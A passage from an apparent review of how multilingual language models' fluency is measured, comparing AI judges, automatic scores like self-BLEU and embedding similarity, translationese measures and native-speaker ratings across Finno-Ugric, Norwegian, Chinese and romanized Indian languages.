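The researchers also calculated two scores that need no judge. The first is vocabulary diversity, the number of distinct words divided by the total number of words. Longer texts repeat more words, so they averaged this ratio over stretches of 100 words. The second, self-BLEU, uses the word-overlap metric BLEU to compare a model's dialogues with each other. A high self-BLEU means that the model keeps reusing the same phrases. The table gives the range across the six models:

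| Measure | Estonian | Finnish | Hungarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary diversity | 0.48–0.81 | 0.45–0.70 | 0.49–0.76 |
| Self-BLEU | 0.05–0.14 | 0.11–0.30 | 0.22–0.35 |

By these figures, the Estonian dialogues were the most varied and the least repetitive. Chung and Freienthal suggest inflection is the reason. The English phrases "the house", "in the house" and "from the house" contain eight words, four of them distinct, for a ratio of 0.5. The Estonian equivalents, *maja*, *majas* and *majast*, are three distinct words, so the ratio is 1. Inflection lowers self-BLEU as well as BLEU.

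Inflection is unlikely to explain much of the difference. The researchers reduced every word to its dictionary form before counting, which would turn all three Estonian words into *maja*, and Finnish and Hungarian are also highly inflected. The software may have contributed, since the researchers used one program to find dictionary forms in Estonian and another for the other two languages. Errors in the generated text could also raise diversity, because a misspelt or invented word usually counts as a new one, so a high score might be a sign of worse Estonian.

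Vocabulary diversity also shows that a measure can rank models consistently across languages without ranking them correctly by fluency. In all three languages, Command-R had a more varied vocabulary than Llama 3.3 70B, but the judge rated Command-R much less fluent.

### Comparing the judge with native speakers

Chung and Freienthal say developers can use AI judges "with confidence" to compare grammar, readability and fluency across languages. A stable ranking across languages does not justify this by itself, because a judge with the same bias in every language would also produce one. For example, GPT-5-mini could favor the top-ranked GPT-4.1-mini because both come from OpenAI. The review *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* lists a model's preference for its own output among the known faults of AI judges, and a preference for related models would have a similar effect.

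Using several judges would help detect such a bias, but only one study in the review combined different judges' verdicts. Chung and Freienthal compared six judges, but only on how well they recovered the prompt settings from Finnish dialogues. Chung and Freienthal also translated the judge's instructions into Estonian. This changed the models' average fluency scores by at most 0.05, so the language of the instructions does not explain the low Estonian scores.

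The human evidence covers only Estonian. Three native speakers rated the fluency of 100 dialogues on a similar 0-to-3 scale, and the average was 2.11. Their agreement was only fair, with a kappa of 0.321. This may understate how close they were if the calculation treated a 2 and a 3 as complete disagreement. Even so, their ratings are a weak standard for testing a judge.

The paper reports neither a human ranking of the six models nor a correlation between the judge and the raters. Even the averages are hard to compare, because the paper does not identify which models wrote the 100 dialogues. The study therefore does not show whether the judge's fluency ranking is right in any of the three languages.

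The raters' comments give a reason for caution. Raters found most dialogues logical, but they thought many sounded written by an upper-intermediate learner, or they could recognize the English phrase behind the Estonian. One agent introduced himself as *Harald siin*, literally "Harald here", where an Estonian would more likely say *Mina olen Harald*, "I am Harald". Another dialogue used *kuid* and *ning*, literary words for "but" and "and" that people rarely use in speech. Both dialogues got a fluency score of 1.

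Human evidence is better for other languages. In *Findings of the WMT25 Multilingual Instruction Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025), people rated 16 models' answers to 46 open-ended questions in ten languages, none of them Finno-Ugric. They scored each answer from 1 to 7 on naturalness, coherence and how well it followed instructions. Every model scored lowest on naturalness.

AI judges then rated the same answers. Claude 4 and GPT-4.1 put 95% of the pairs of models in the same order as people did (a tau of 0.90). Small judges did much worse, and Mistral 7B matched the human order for only 55% of pairs. These figures support using a large model to rank others by overall quality, though not necessarily by fluency alone.

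The judges were far less reliable on individual answers. When they compared the naturalness of two answers to the same question, with ties allowed, they agreed with people only 40–55% of the time. Averaging over many answers can cancel out such errors, but not when a cut-off is applied to each text separately.

On a summarization task, GPT-4.1 ordered 91% of model pairs correctly, even though it gave perfect scores to almost every summary from at least four of the models. A cut-off based on its scores would have accepted nearly all of those models' summaries.

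### Rank reversal and double-centering

Changing the judge can also cause problems, because which judge gives higher scores can depend on the language. Mahmood and colleagues had six AI judges score the results of 55 programming tasks from 0 to 100, with prompts in eight languages. On average, GPT-4o gave scores 35.6 points higher than GPT-5.4 did in English but 11.3 points lower in Spanish. The researchers call this rank reversal and found it in seven of the 15 pairs of judges.

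This does not contradict Chung and Freienthal, because it concerns the order of the judges' scores, not the order of the models that wrote the texts. But if different judges score different models, such as GPT-4o scoring one and GPT-5.4 another, which model ranks higher could depend on the language.

Their correction, which removes each judge's own shift in each language, is called double-centering, and it can undo a reversal. In this invented example, judge A averages 65 across the two languages, judge B averages 60 and the overall average is 62.5:

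| Scores | Judge A | Judge B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, original | 80 | 60 | 70 |
| Spanish, original | 50 | 60 | 55 |
| English, own shift | +7.5 | −7.5 | 0 |
| Spanish, own shift | −7.5 | +7.5 | 0 |
| English, corrected | 72.5 | 67.5 | 70 |
| Spanish, corrected | 57.5 | 52.5 | 55 |

Judge A's own shift in English is 80 − 65 − 70 + 62.5, or 7.5. After the correction, judge A scores five points above judge B in both languages, so the reversal disappears. The 15-point gap between English and Spanish remains.

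Double-centering always produces the same order of judges in every language on the data used to calculate it, so a fairer test uses tasks left out of the calculation. On those tasks, the average tau between languages rose from 0.65 to 0.90. This shows that the judges' shifts were fairly consistent from task to task, but not that the corrected scores were more accurate.

Mahmood and colleagues also compared a panel of five judges with human preferences in seven languages. Agreement rose from 68.7% to 76.6% after the correction, but the method as described does not explain this gain. The shifts in each language add up to zero, so the judges' average stays the same, as the last column of the table shows, and a decision based on it should not change. The gain may come from the treatment of ties, which counted as disagreement.

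Double-centering can also remove real differences. Applying it to Chung and Freienthal's table of models would give every model the same gap between Finnish and Estonian, removing any special weakness of Llama 3.1 8B in Estonian. Mahmood and colleagues warn of a similar problem with judges that really are better in some languages than in others.

### Training a judge to recognize bad text

In *MTQ-Eval*, Pokharel and Agrawal (2025) tried to train judges to tell good text from bad, instead of correcting a judge's scores. They took 20 passages in each of 115 languages and made a flawed copy of each by swapping three to six words. They then trained two small models to accept the originals and reject the copies, which required no human ratings.

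The test used new passages, one at a time. The scores below are correlations between the models' verdicts and the correct ones, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance:

| Model | Lower-resource languages, before | After | Higher-resource languages, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.50 |

Half of the test passages were flawed. If a model missed flawed passages as often as it flagged sound ones, a correlation of 0.50 would mean that it classified about 75% of passages correctly, and 0.07 would mean about 54%. Training helped most in languages with plenty of text, and Aya Expanse became slightly worse in the others.

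Swapping words is also a poor way to imitate bad writing in some languages. In Finnish, *Koira puri miestä* and *Miestä puri koira* both mean "The dog bit the man", because the ending of *miestä* marks the man as the one bitten. A judge trained to prefer one over the other would learn to reject a grammatical sentence. Pokharel and Agrawal acknowledge that shuffling may affect languages with flexible word order differently. Shuffling also does not imitate the faults that the Estonian raters described, which were mostly unnatural word choices.

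### A cut-off for Finnish and English

Researchers still use a single cut-off score across languages that include Finnish. In *Task-Preserving Multilingual Instruction Tuning for Open-Ended QA in WMT 2026 MIST*, Sant, Luque and Escolano (2026) describe their entry in WMT26's *Multilingual Instruction Shared Task* (2026), a competition for models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. They gave Qwen3-8B the same 100 prompts in each of ten languages. A Gemma 4 judge scored the answers from 1 to 5, and they counted a 4 or 5 as acceptable.

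After further training, the model's average score fell from 4.49 to 4.35 in English and rose from 2.65 to 2.90 in Finnish. The acceptance rate over all ten languages rose from 49.6% to 62.6%. Sant and colleagues warn that AI judges may be unevenly calibrated between languages, so the low Finnish average could reflect the judge's calibration as well as the quality of the answers.

In the official results, three AI judges voted on whether each answer met the requirements in its prompt. The trained model scored 91.4 out of 100 in English and 47.8 in Finnish, ranking second of seven teams in English but sixth in Finnish. Judges that were equally harsh on all Finnish answers would have lowered every team's score without changing the order. The drop in rank therefore suggests that the model's Finnish answers were weak compared with its rivals', but it does not show how much of the 44-point gap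 between the languages came from harsh judging.

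## English-like phrasing that standard benchmarks do not detect

The Estonian raters who recognized English phrases behind a model's Estonian had noticed a common fault. Most models learn mainly from English, and they can carry its word choices and sentence structures into other languages without breaking any rule of grammar. Guo, Conia and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Have an English "Accent"?*, give an example from Llama 3.1 8B. In a Chinese school essay about a ping-pong contest, the model wrote:

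*shènglìzhě* (winner) *bèi* (passive marker) *xuānbù* (announce) *chūlái* (out)

The model's Chinese sentence means "the winner was announced", which is ordinary English. It is grammatical but unusual in Chinese, because Chinese uses the passive far less than English does and the sentence sounds too formal for the essay. After further training, the model wrote instead that the fastest player won.

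Models can also carry over English writing conventions. Native speakers who tested the Polish models in *PLLuM* (2025) saw emails in correct Polish that opened and closed with stock phrases translated from English.

Perplexity may reward English-like phrasing. In *I play of the cello*, Nakai, Hsu and colleagues (2026) built 5,583 sentence pairs in seven languages to compare native constructions with literal translations of foreign ones. Models often gave the English-derived version a higher probability than the native one. Multiple-choice benchmarks miss the problem because the model only has to pick an answer, not write one.

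### Comparing a model's writing with native writing

Hundreds of passive sentences in Chinese suggest English influence more strongly than one does, so Guo and colleagues measured large collections of text instead of single answers. They chose 3,722 topics that were popular on the English, Chinese and French Wikipedias and had six models describe each topic in all three languages. They then compared the models' descriptions with Wikipedia's own, which they treated as native writing.

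Their lexical measure compares word choice:

1. Split the human and model texts into words, leaving out punctuation and numbers.
2. Calculate each word's share of the human text (P) and of the model text (Q).
3. Average the two shares to get M.
4. Add up the following over all words:

lexical divergence = ½ × sum of P log(P / M) + ½ × sum of Q log(Q / M)

With base-2 logarithms, the divergence is 0 if the word shares are identical and 1 if the texts have no words in common. For example, a language might have two words for "begin" that people use equally often, while a model uses one of them 90% of the time. For these two words alone, the average shares, M, are 0.7 and 0.3, and the divergence is about 0.15, or 15%.

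The syntactic measure compares sentence structure:

1. A parser labels each word as a noun, verb and so on, and links it to the words it depends on.
2. A program compares every pair of sentences by counting matching labels. It counts again after adding the labels of directly linked words, and once more after going one link further. In "She sleeps" and "Dogs bark", the verbs match in the first count but not in the second, because one is linked to a pronoun and the other to a noun.
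3. The similarities, scaled from 0 to 1, go into this formula:

syntactic divergence = average among human sentences + average among model sentences − 2 × average between human and model sentences

If the averages were 0.50, 0.60 and 0.45, the divergence would be 0.50 + 0.60 − 2 × 0.45, or 0.20. If the model's sentences had the same mix of structures as the human ones, the divergence would be 0.

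Different people also write differently, so the researchers compared human texts with other human texts to get a baseline for each language. These are the results as percentages, where lower means closer to native writing:

| Text | Words, English | Words, Chinese | Words, French | Structure, English | Structure, Chinese | Structure, French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human baseline | 23.1 | 25.9 | 24.3 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
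| Qwen1.5 7B | 30.4 | 41.0 | 38.4 | 22.2 | 23.3 | 24.2 |
| Qwen2 7B | 25.3 | 37.1 | 31.2 | 13.7 | 20.7 | 12.1 |
| Mistral v0.3 7B | 23.3 | 39.0 | 28.7 | 13.6 | 17.3 | 12.7 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 25.1 | 34.8 | 31.3 | 14.8 | 12.8 | 14.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 29.0 | 36.9 | 32.2 | 17.7 | 15.5 | 17.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.8 | 33.3 | 31.5 | 16.8 | 10.3 | 11.3 |

In word choice, the models averaged 3.6 points above the human baseline in English, 8.0 in French and 11.1 in Chinese. Sentence structure shows no such pattern, and Guo and colleagues warn against comparing structural scores between languages because the parser analyses some languages in more detail than others. Still, all six models were far from the baseline even in English, so a high score alone does not indicate English influence.

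To look for that influence directly, the researchers counted grammatical patterns that are common in English and rare in Chinese. These are the counts per 40,000 word sequences:

| Pattern | Native English | Native Chinese | Llama 3.1's Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective, "and", adjective | 37 | 4 | 22 |
| Pronoun, auxiliary, verb ("he was named") | 175 | 10 | 56 |
| Preposition, determiner, noun, preposition ("at the end of") | 300 | 3 | 22 |

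Llama 3.1 used these English-like patterns five to seven times as often as native writers of Chinese did. The researchers chose the patterns as examples, so the figures do not measure how much of the model's Chinese follows English.

In *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models*, Valentini, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier for each language to tell human translations from original writing, using features such as function words and sequences of word types. Accuracy was above 99% in English, German, Spanish and Greek, and 87.5% in Pashto. They then ran the classifiers on text by Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. Both models' writing showed some translationese in every language, though less in English than in the others. The English result is a useful control because translation from English can't explain odd phrasing in English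 text.

Guo and colleagues found that Llama 3.1's Chinese was closer to native writing than Qwen2's in both words and structure. Yet on CMMLU, a standard multiple-choice test of knowledge in Chinese, Qwen2 scored 80.1% and Llama 3.1 scored 55.4%. The researchers suspect that Qwen2 learned from more machine-generated text, but neither developer has published the full contents of its training data.

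### What native reference text does and does not solve

This method avoids an English cut-off because each language has its own reference text and baseline. Llama 3.1's lexical score in Chinese, for example, is 33.3, which is 7.4 points above the Chinese baseline. However, nobody has established how large a gap from the baseline readers would notice or accept. The score also describes a whole collection of texts, so it cannot be used to judge whether a single answer is good enough to show a user.

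The method also assumes that the reference text was written natively and covers similar content. Some Wikipedia articles start as translations from English, which would make English-like phrasing look normal. A difference in content can raise the lexical score, for example if a model writes about an actor's films and Wikipedia covers the actor's family. The method needs a word splitter and parser that work well, which rules out many lower-resource languages. For languages that build long words from many parts, Guo and colleagues suggest counting the parts instead of whole words.

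The score also depends on settings that a developer could change without changing the model. Making the models' word choices more random brought the vocabulary of every model's Chinese closer to that of the human texts. Giving the models instructions in English instead of Chinese made their Chinese output less natural.

The most serious gap is that the measures have no human validation. The researchers tried to collect ratings, but annotators found it hard to judge naturalness from single texts.

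### Training a model away from English phrasing

Guo and colleagues also tried to correct English-like phrasing in Chinese. They started with essays and answers by Chinese writers, then had a model translate each one into English and back. The back-translation usually kept the meaning but picked up English-like wording. They trained Llama 3.1 and Qwen2 on these pairs with direct preference optimization, which makes the original text more probable relative to the back-translation.

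Sentence structure improved most on question answering, where divergence fell from 12.2 to 9.4 for Llama 3.1 and from 12.3 to 10.8 for Qwen2. On essays, it improved by at most 1.2 points. Word choice hardly changed: the largest gain was 1.2 points, and the score got slightly worse in one test. The measures varied by up to 5% across repeated samples, more than any change in word choice, so those changes could be noise. CMMLU scores rose by less than half a point, which suggests that the training did not harm the models' knowledge.

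The preferred texts in training and the reference texts in the test came from the same datasets. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect the style of those essays and answers, not native Chinese in general.

### Training on translated text: benchmarks, an AI judge and people

Machine translation is also an inexpensive way to get training text in languages that have little of it. In *MultiSynt/MT*, Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues (2026) translated about 100 billion tokens of English web pages into 36 languages, using two versions of a large translation model, Tower+ 72B and Tower+ 9B, and the much smaller OPUS-MT systems. They then trained language models of about 1.7 billion parameters on either the translations or HPLT 2.0, a collection of web text written mostly by people in each language.

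On multiple-choice benchmarks, models trained on OPUS-MT translations needed only 28 billion tokens to match the score that models trained on native text reached after 100 billion. After 100 billion tokens, the models trained on translations scored about 15% higher. These figures are averages over Danish, Dutch, Italian, Portuguese and Swedish.

The same benchmarks could not distinguish good translations from poor ones. Native speakers of seven languages rated Tower+ 72B's translations well above OPUS-MT's. But in Swedish, the only language with a model for every translation system, the three models' benchmark scores were almost identical.

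An AI judge did detect the difference. Idahl and colleagues had each model continue 100 sentence openings in each of five languages, then asked DeepSeek V3.1 whether the continuation was more fluent than one from a model trained on native text. Models trained on Tower+ translations won more often than those trained on OPUS-MT translations, in line with the human ratings of the translations. On average, all the models trained on translations did at least as well as the native-text models.

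People who compared continuations side by side, without knowing which model wrote them, mostly preferred the native-text models. There were 482 human judgments in the six languages with at least 20 each:

| Language | Part of the AI judge's average? | Model with more human wins |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish | yes | native text (243 judgments) |
| Finnish | yes | native text |
| Spanish | yes | native text (20 judgments) |
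| German, Italian | yes | too few judgments |
| Dutch | no | native text |
| Danish | no | native text |
| Norwegian Bokmål | no | translated text |

Both the judge's results and the human ratings indicate that translation quality matters, but they seem to differ on whether translated text is as good as native text. Human raters favoured native text in all three languages that both evaluations covered. The judge's published win rates are averages over its five languages, so the difference may not hold in each one. The human results also combine the models from all the translation systems.

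Idahl and colleagues call the human results preliminary. If there were no ties, 20 Spanish judgments would have to split at least 15 to 5 to be statistically significant, while a split of about 137 to 106 would be enough in Swedish.

The benchmark gains are also not clear evidence that translation helps. The English pages came from a high-quality selection, and Idahl and colleagues accept that this could explain the whole gain. Many of the benchmarks were themselves translated from English, which may favour models trained on translated text. For the science test ARC-Challenge, 82% of the training documents closest in content to the questions came from the translated collection.

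Models trained on native text did better on tests by Norwegian authors, which involved completing Norwegian idioms and answering quiz questions from Norway's public broadcaster. On Norwegian versions of two English common-sense tests, models trained on translations did better late in training. The idiom result is compatible with the human preference for translated text in Bokmål, one of the two written standards of Norwegian, because a short continuation can read well without containing an idiom.

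### Do AI judges prefer translated wording?

A preference for translated wording, which Zhang and colleagues report in GPT-4o, could explain why DeepSeek was kinder than people to models trained on translations. Their score covers GPT-4o's choices between human texts and back-translations, leaving out any that changed when the order was reversed:

bias score = consistent choices of the back-translation / all consistent choices

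Zhang and colleagues treat a higher score as more bias, but a judge that chose at random would score 0.5. Only a score above 0.5 would mean the judge prefers back-translations. In one of their tests, a judge with ordinary fine-tuning scored 0.247, so it chose the human text about three times out of four.

GPT-4o's score was close to zero in high-resource languages and higher in lower-resource ones. This is good evidence that it identifies the human version less reliably in lower-resource languages, but not that it generally favors translated wording. The human texts were not always native, because they came from Belebele, which Idahl and colleagues list among the benchmarks translated from English. Outside English, GPT-4o was therefore often comparing a person's translation with a machine's. Zhang and colleagues report similar results on news summaries and on Aya, a dataset that Guo and colleagues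 describe as native.

Predictability may be part of the cause. GPT-4o chose back-translations more often when they were easier to predict from an English version of the text. Zhang and colleagues used this finding to train a judge that keeps signs of translation separate from the information it uses to judge quality. This lowered the bias score from 0.247 to 0.083.

DeepSeek was not part of this study, and it ranked the models trained on the weakest translations last. It may somewhat favor translated wording, but that alone does not determine its rankings.

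### Norwegian: native speakers and a scorer trained on their language

Samuel and colleagues collected further evidence from five native Norwegian speakers, comparing three chat models derived from Mistral Nemo 12B. Two had extra training on Norwegian text. One of these was then trained to answer questions using machine-translated examples, and the other through reinforcement learning on its own Norwegian answers, scored by an AI judge. The third was Mistral's own multilingual chat model.

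Each speaker compared 300 pairs of answers for fluency alone. The guidelines warned against literal translations such as *gjøre en forskjell* ("make a difference") and *være for salg* ("be for sale"). These are the win rates, with ties counting as half a win:

| Comparison | Win rate of the first model |
|---|---|
| Own answers against translated examples | 67.5% |
| Own answers against Mistral's chat model | 91.8% |
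| Translated examples against Mistral's chat model | 87.5% |

The Norwegian model that learned from its own answers won about 51% of its comparisons with the other model, lost about 16%, and tied the rest. Samuel and colleagues attribute most of the difference to occasional translationese. For example, one answer from the other model described Eurovision as taking place *på en natt i mai*, a literal translation of "on a night in May", but Norwegian does not need the preposition *på* here.

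The researchers also trained an automatic fluency scorer for Norwegian on pairs of better and worse text. Some pairs contrasted learners' sentences with corrected versions, to train it on grammar, and others contrasted Norwegian sentences with back-translations, to train it to detect translated wording. When the speakers had a preference, the scorer agreed with their majority choice 85.5% of the time, slightly more often than individual speakers did (83.2%).

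That result is impressive because each speaker's own vote counted towards the majority. But two-thirds of the pairs included Mistral's chat model, which was usually easy to beat, so the scorer may be less accurate on close comparisons. The study also tested only the scorer's ranking, not a cut-off score.

According to this scorer, translation quality also affects fluency here. Fine-tuning on translations by a Tower+ model gave a score of 85.7%, compared with 68.2% for translations by a small OPUS system. The fluency of the AI judge used in training made almost no difference. Qwen 2.5 14B scored only 39.0% on its own Norwegian, but a model trained with it as the judge reached 93.1%. The judge graded overall quality and the model learned only from its own wording, so the model was not exposed to the judge's clumsy Norwegian.

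### Errors per 100 words in Latvian and Estonian

Another approach is to count errors. Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026), in *TildeOpen LLM*, asked two professional editors in each language to mark every error in Latvian and Estonian texts by three models. Severe errors included wrong grammar, punctuation and invented words, while moderate ones included poor style and phrases borrowed from English. The table compares the counts with scores on MultiBLiMP, a grammar test, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, both averaged over many languages:

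| Model | Latvian errors per 100 words | Estonian errors per 100 words | MultiBLiMP | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TildeOpen 30B | under 1 | slightly more than in Latvian | 99.0% | 59.9% |
| EuroLLM 22B | 3 | almost twice TildeOpen's | 96.4% | 59.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | almost 10 | over three times TildeOpen's | 95.7% | 69.3% |

Gemma 2 showed the most knowledge but wrote the worst Latvian, with nearly 400 errors in 3,957 words. The grammar test ranked the models in the same order as the editors did, but a gap of only 3.3 points on the test corresponded to a tenfold difference in errors.

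The samples were small, about 2,000 to 4,000 words per model and language, and the published totals do not separate English phrasing from missing commas. A cut-off based on these error counts would also be hard to apply across languages because average sentence length differs. At the average lengths in *Apples to Apples?*, one error per sentence would be about 12 errors per 100 words in English and 20 in Finnish.

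### Which faults each measure can detect

| Measure | Can detect | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | wording that the model finds improbable | literal translations that the model finds probable |
| Multiple-choice benchmarks | gaps in knowledge and comprehension | how the model writes |
| Comparison with native text | words and structures that a model uses too often or too rarely | a single odd phrase |
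| Translationese classifier | grammatical habits typical of translations | mistranslated idioms made of ordinary words |
| Idiom test | unfamiliarity with fixed expressions | awkward wording elsewhere |
| AI judge of fluency | large differences between models | small differences that native speakers notice |
| Scorer trained on one language | the kinds of errors and translated wording in its training pairs | other kinds of fault |
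| Native speakers' choices | which of two texts sounds better | whether either is good enough |
| Editors' error counts | individual mistakes and borrowed phrases | text that is correct but bland |

A developer who wants to remove English phrasing from a Finnish chatbot would need at least a comparison with native text, which could reveal patterns too subtle to notice in one answer, and Finnish readers, who could identify the phrases that sound wrong. Readers can also notice the wrong level of formality, which automatic scores missed in the Indian languages studied in *The Invisible Gap* (2026).

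## Romanized Indian languages: automatic scores against native speakers

Many people in India romanize their own language, meaning they type it in Latin letters. For example, *Aap kaise hain* ("how are you?") is romanized Hindi, which is usually written in the Devanagari script. In *Script Gap*, Khullar, Desai and colleagues (2025) studied WhatsApp messages to a maternal health organisation. They found that 83% of the Hindi messages and 73% of the Telugu messages were romanized, as were 45% of the messages in their Kannada sample.

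A chatbot should reply in romanized text to users who write that way. *The Invisible Gap* compared automatic scores for such replies with native speakers' judgments. The automatic scores ranked the models in roughly the right order, but they were far too high for individual failures, and an answer entirely in English could get a perfect score.

### No standard spelling

Phones have keyboards for Indian scripts, but many people find typing in Latin letters faster and easier, according to Kumar, Kakadiya and colleagues in *Sentence-Level Back-Transliteration of Romanized Indian Languages*. Indian languages have no standard Latin spelling system in common use, as Chinese does with pinyin, so people spell words roughly as they sound. Roark, Wolf-Sonkin and colleagues (2020), in *Processing South Asian Languages Written in the Latin Script*, cite a blog post whose commenters spelled the Hindi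 word for "corruption" as *bhrastachar*, *bhrashtachar*, *barashtachaar* and *bharastachar*. They also asked native speakers to romanize thousands of words and collected an average of 1.8 spellings per word in Hindi, 2.0 in Kannada, 2.3 in Telugu and 4.2 in Gujarati.

One spelling can also stand for several words. *Sir* may be the English title or the Hindi word for "head", as in *mere sir me dard hai*, "my head hurts".

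This variation distorts measures built on standard text. In Kumar and colleagues' data, the same Hindi sentences contained about 26,300 distinct words in Devanagari and 41,600 in Latin letters, so a count of distinct words would make the romanized version look much more varied. Like differences in word endings, spelling differences lower BLEU and, to a lesser extent, chrF. Perplexity rises when a writer chooses a rare spelling, even if readers would hardly notice it. For this reason, Gawande and Singh (2026) reported a form of perplexity only for the native-script versions of the conversations in *IndicTalk*, a collection of machine-written Indian conversations.

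One remedy is to convert romanized text to the native script first. Khullar and colleagues found that this helped models sort messages by urgency. When GPT-4o did the conversion, Qwen3-80B's score rose from 70.5 to 78.0, almost matching its 78.2 on messages originally in native script. Conversion is riskier for scoring fluency, because the converter's mistakes would count against the writer. Kumar and colleagues report that even after training for conversion, Llama 3.1 got about a fifth of the words wrong in Hindi and Kannada and a quarter in Telugu.

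### Four models and three native speakers

*The Invisible Gap* used 142 English questions and answers from OpenAssistant, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3.5-35B each put them into romanized Hindi, Telugu and Kannada, which produced 1,704 answers. The task was therefore closer to translation than to conversation. The models could keep English words where this made the text easier to read, as many Indian writers do.

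Three native speakers, one per language, rated 24 answers each. The rubric had ten items, but the published totals use five of them: naturalness and usability, worth 3 points each, and grammar, word choice and register, worth 2 each. Register is how well the formality of the wording suits the situation. A total of 11 or 12 meant high quality, 8 to 10 meant usable with minor edits, and 7 or less meant the rater would not use the answer.

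Two automatic measures compared all the answers with their English originals. BERTScore matches each token in one text with the most similar token in the other, while embedding similarity compares the whole texts.

### Why an answer left in English scores 1.000

An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual comparison between two vectors, a and b, is cosine similarity:

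similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (length of a × length of b)

The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Real vectors contain many numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the English answer has the vector (3, 4) and a good Telugu version has (4, 3). Both have a length of 5, so their similarity is (12 + 12) / 25, or 0.96. If the model returns the English answer unchanged, the two vectors are identical and the similarity is (9 + 16) / 25, or 1, which is the highest score any translation could get.

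The study used the embedding model BGE-M3, which *M3-Embedding* (2024) tests on searches within and across languages. Cross-language search works better when an English question and a Hindi page on the same subject have similar vectors. But that similarity makes the model a poor judge of whether an answer is in the language and script the user asked for.

These are five of the study's examples:

| Answer | Embedding similarity | Native speaker's score out of 12 |
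|---|---|---|
| Claude: natural romanized Hindi | 0.84 | 11 |
| Gemini: Telugu with a Russian word in Cyrillic | 0.81 | 3 |
| Gemini: Kannada with a word in Telugu script | 0.82 | 2 |
| Qwen: English recipe instead of Kannada | 0.98 | 0 |
| Qwen: exact English copy instead of Telugu | 1.00 | 0 |

A cut-off of 0.80 would accept all five, and one of 0.90 would accept only the two English ones. Qwen's genuine romanized Telugu averaged 0.67. BERTScore has the same fault. Across Qwen's answers, it correlated at 0.955 with the share of words that matched the English original.

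The problem comes partly from using English text as the reference. In *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali*, Pant, Newpane and colleagues (2026) compared models' answers with romanized Nepali references instead. Before training, 54–92% of the models' answers were mostly English. Scores on a version of chrF rose from 10–14 before training to about 30 afterward. But a program had produced the references and spelled each word only one way, while spelling varies in real messages.

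### Checking the language and the script

Simple checks can catch most of these failures. Gemini's main fault was putting native script in the middle of romanized text, which affected 24 of its 142 Telugu answers, 19 in Kannada and 8 in Hindi. A program that looks for non-Latin characters would detect this. It would not detect English, which uses the same letters as romanized Telugu, but counting the words that match the original would catch exact and near copies.

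A developer needs a language identifier to detect when a model writes new English sentences, but these identifiers are less reliable on romanized text. *Improving Informally Romanized Language Identification* (Benton, Gutkin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best earlier systems identified Indian languages with nearly 99% accuracy in native script but only about 80% in Latin letters. Training on text with varied spellings raised the F1 score on romanized text from 74.7% to 88.2%. Part of the difficulty is telling apart similar languages such as Hindi and Urdu. Recognizing English should therefore be easier, although answers that mix languages will still cause some errors.

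English is sometimes the right choice, for example when a user wants help with the grammar of an English email. The researchers counted 41 of Qwen's 51 near-copies as real failures. A language check therefore has to consider the user's request.

It is unclear how often Qwen failed this way in Kannada. *The Invisible Gap* states at one point that 30% of Qwen's Kannada answers were in English, but its detailed counts are much lower, with 19 exact copies among 142 answers (13%), or 16.2% including near-copies.

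### How the models compared

The researchers gave a score of zero to any answer that was empty, an exact English copy, endlessly repetitive or partly in another script. The table shows the averages with these zeros and, calculated from the published counts, the averages if they had left those answers out:

| Model | Native speakers (out of 12) | Similarity, failures as zero | Similarity, failures left out | BERTScore, failures as zero |
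|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 10.73 | 0.790 | 0.794 | 0.657 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9.30 | 0.786 | 0.803 | 0.656 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.91 | 0.686 | 0.784 | 0.578 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 4.48 | 0.641 | 0.703 | 0.587 |

When invalid answers score zero, embedding similarity ranks the models in the same order as the native speakers did. BERTScore also puts GPT-5.5 just ahead of Claude, but it reverses Gemini and Qwen. Claude had nine invalid answers and GPT-5.5 had two, and without them Claude scores higher on similarity. GPT-5.5's first place therefore comes more from the simple checks for invalid answers than from the embeddings.

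Qwen's average combines very different scores across languages. Its Hindi averaged 8.28, which is usable with minor edits, while its Telugu averaged 4.07 and its Kannada 2.86. Embedding similarity ranked the languages in the same order, at 0.787, 0.598 and 0.537, but those numbers don't show that the Hindi is usable and the Kannada is not.

*The Invisible Gap* says the metrics underestimate the difference between GPT-5.5 and Claude by a factor of 357. That figure comes from dividing 1.43 points on a 12-point scale by 0.004 on a scale that runs to 1. It is fairer to measure each gap as a share of the distance between the best and worst models. The gap is 23% of that distance in native speakers' scores and 3% in embedding similarity, which is still a large difference.

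The gap in the human ratings is uncertain. Native speakers rated 72 answers, an average of 18 per model, while the automatic averages cover 426 per model. If each model's ratings had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, a difference of up to about 1.6 points between two models could be chance. The researchers also chose the 72 answers to include known failures, difficult prompts and answers on which the two metrics disagreed. This is a good way to find faults the metrics miss, but the average human ratings do not describe a model's typical answer.

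A model with more Hindi answers in the sample also had an advantage, because the Hindi rater's scores averaged 9.42, compared with 7.11 for Kannada and 6.89 for Telugu. The Hindi rater may simply have been more generous.

The researchers had only one rater per language, so they could not measure agreement between raters. Agreement tends to be weakest on the qualities that matter most here. In *Making Large Language Models Speak Tulu* (2026), a study of a language related to Kannada, raters had a kappa of 0.81 on grammar but 0.58 on fluency and 0.59 on register. The evidence is much stronger for obvious failures, such as a recipe written in English instead of Kannada, because one rater is enough to identify them.

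### Register as a part of quality

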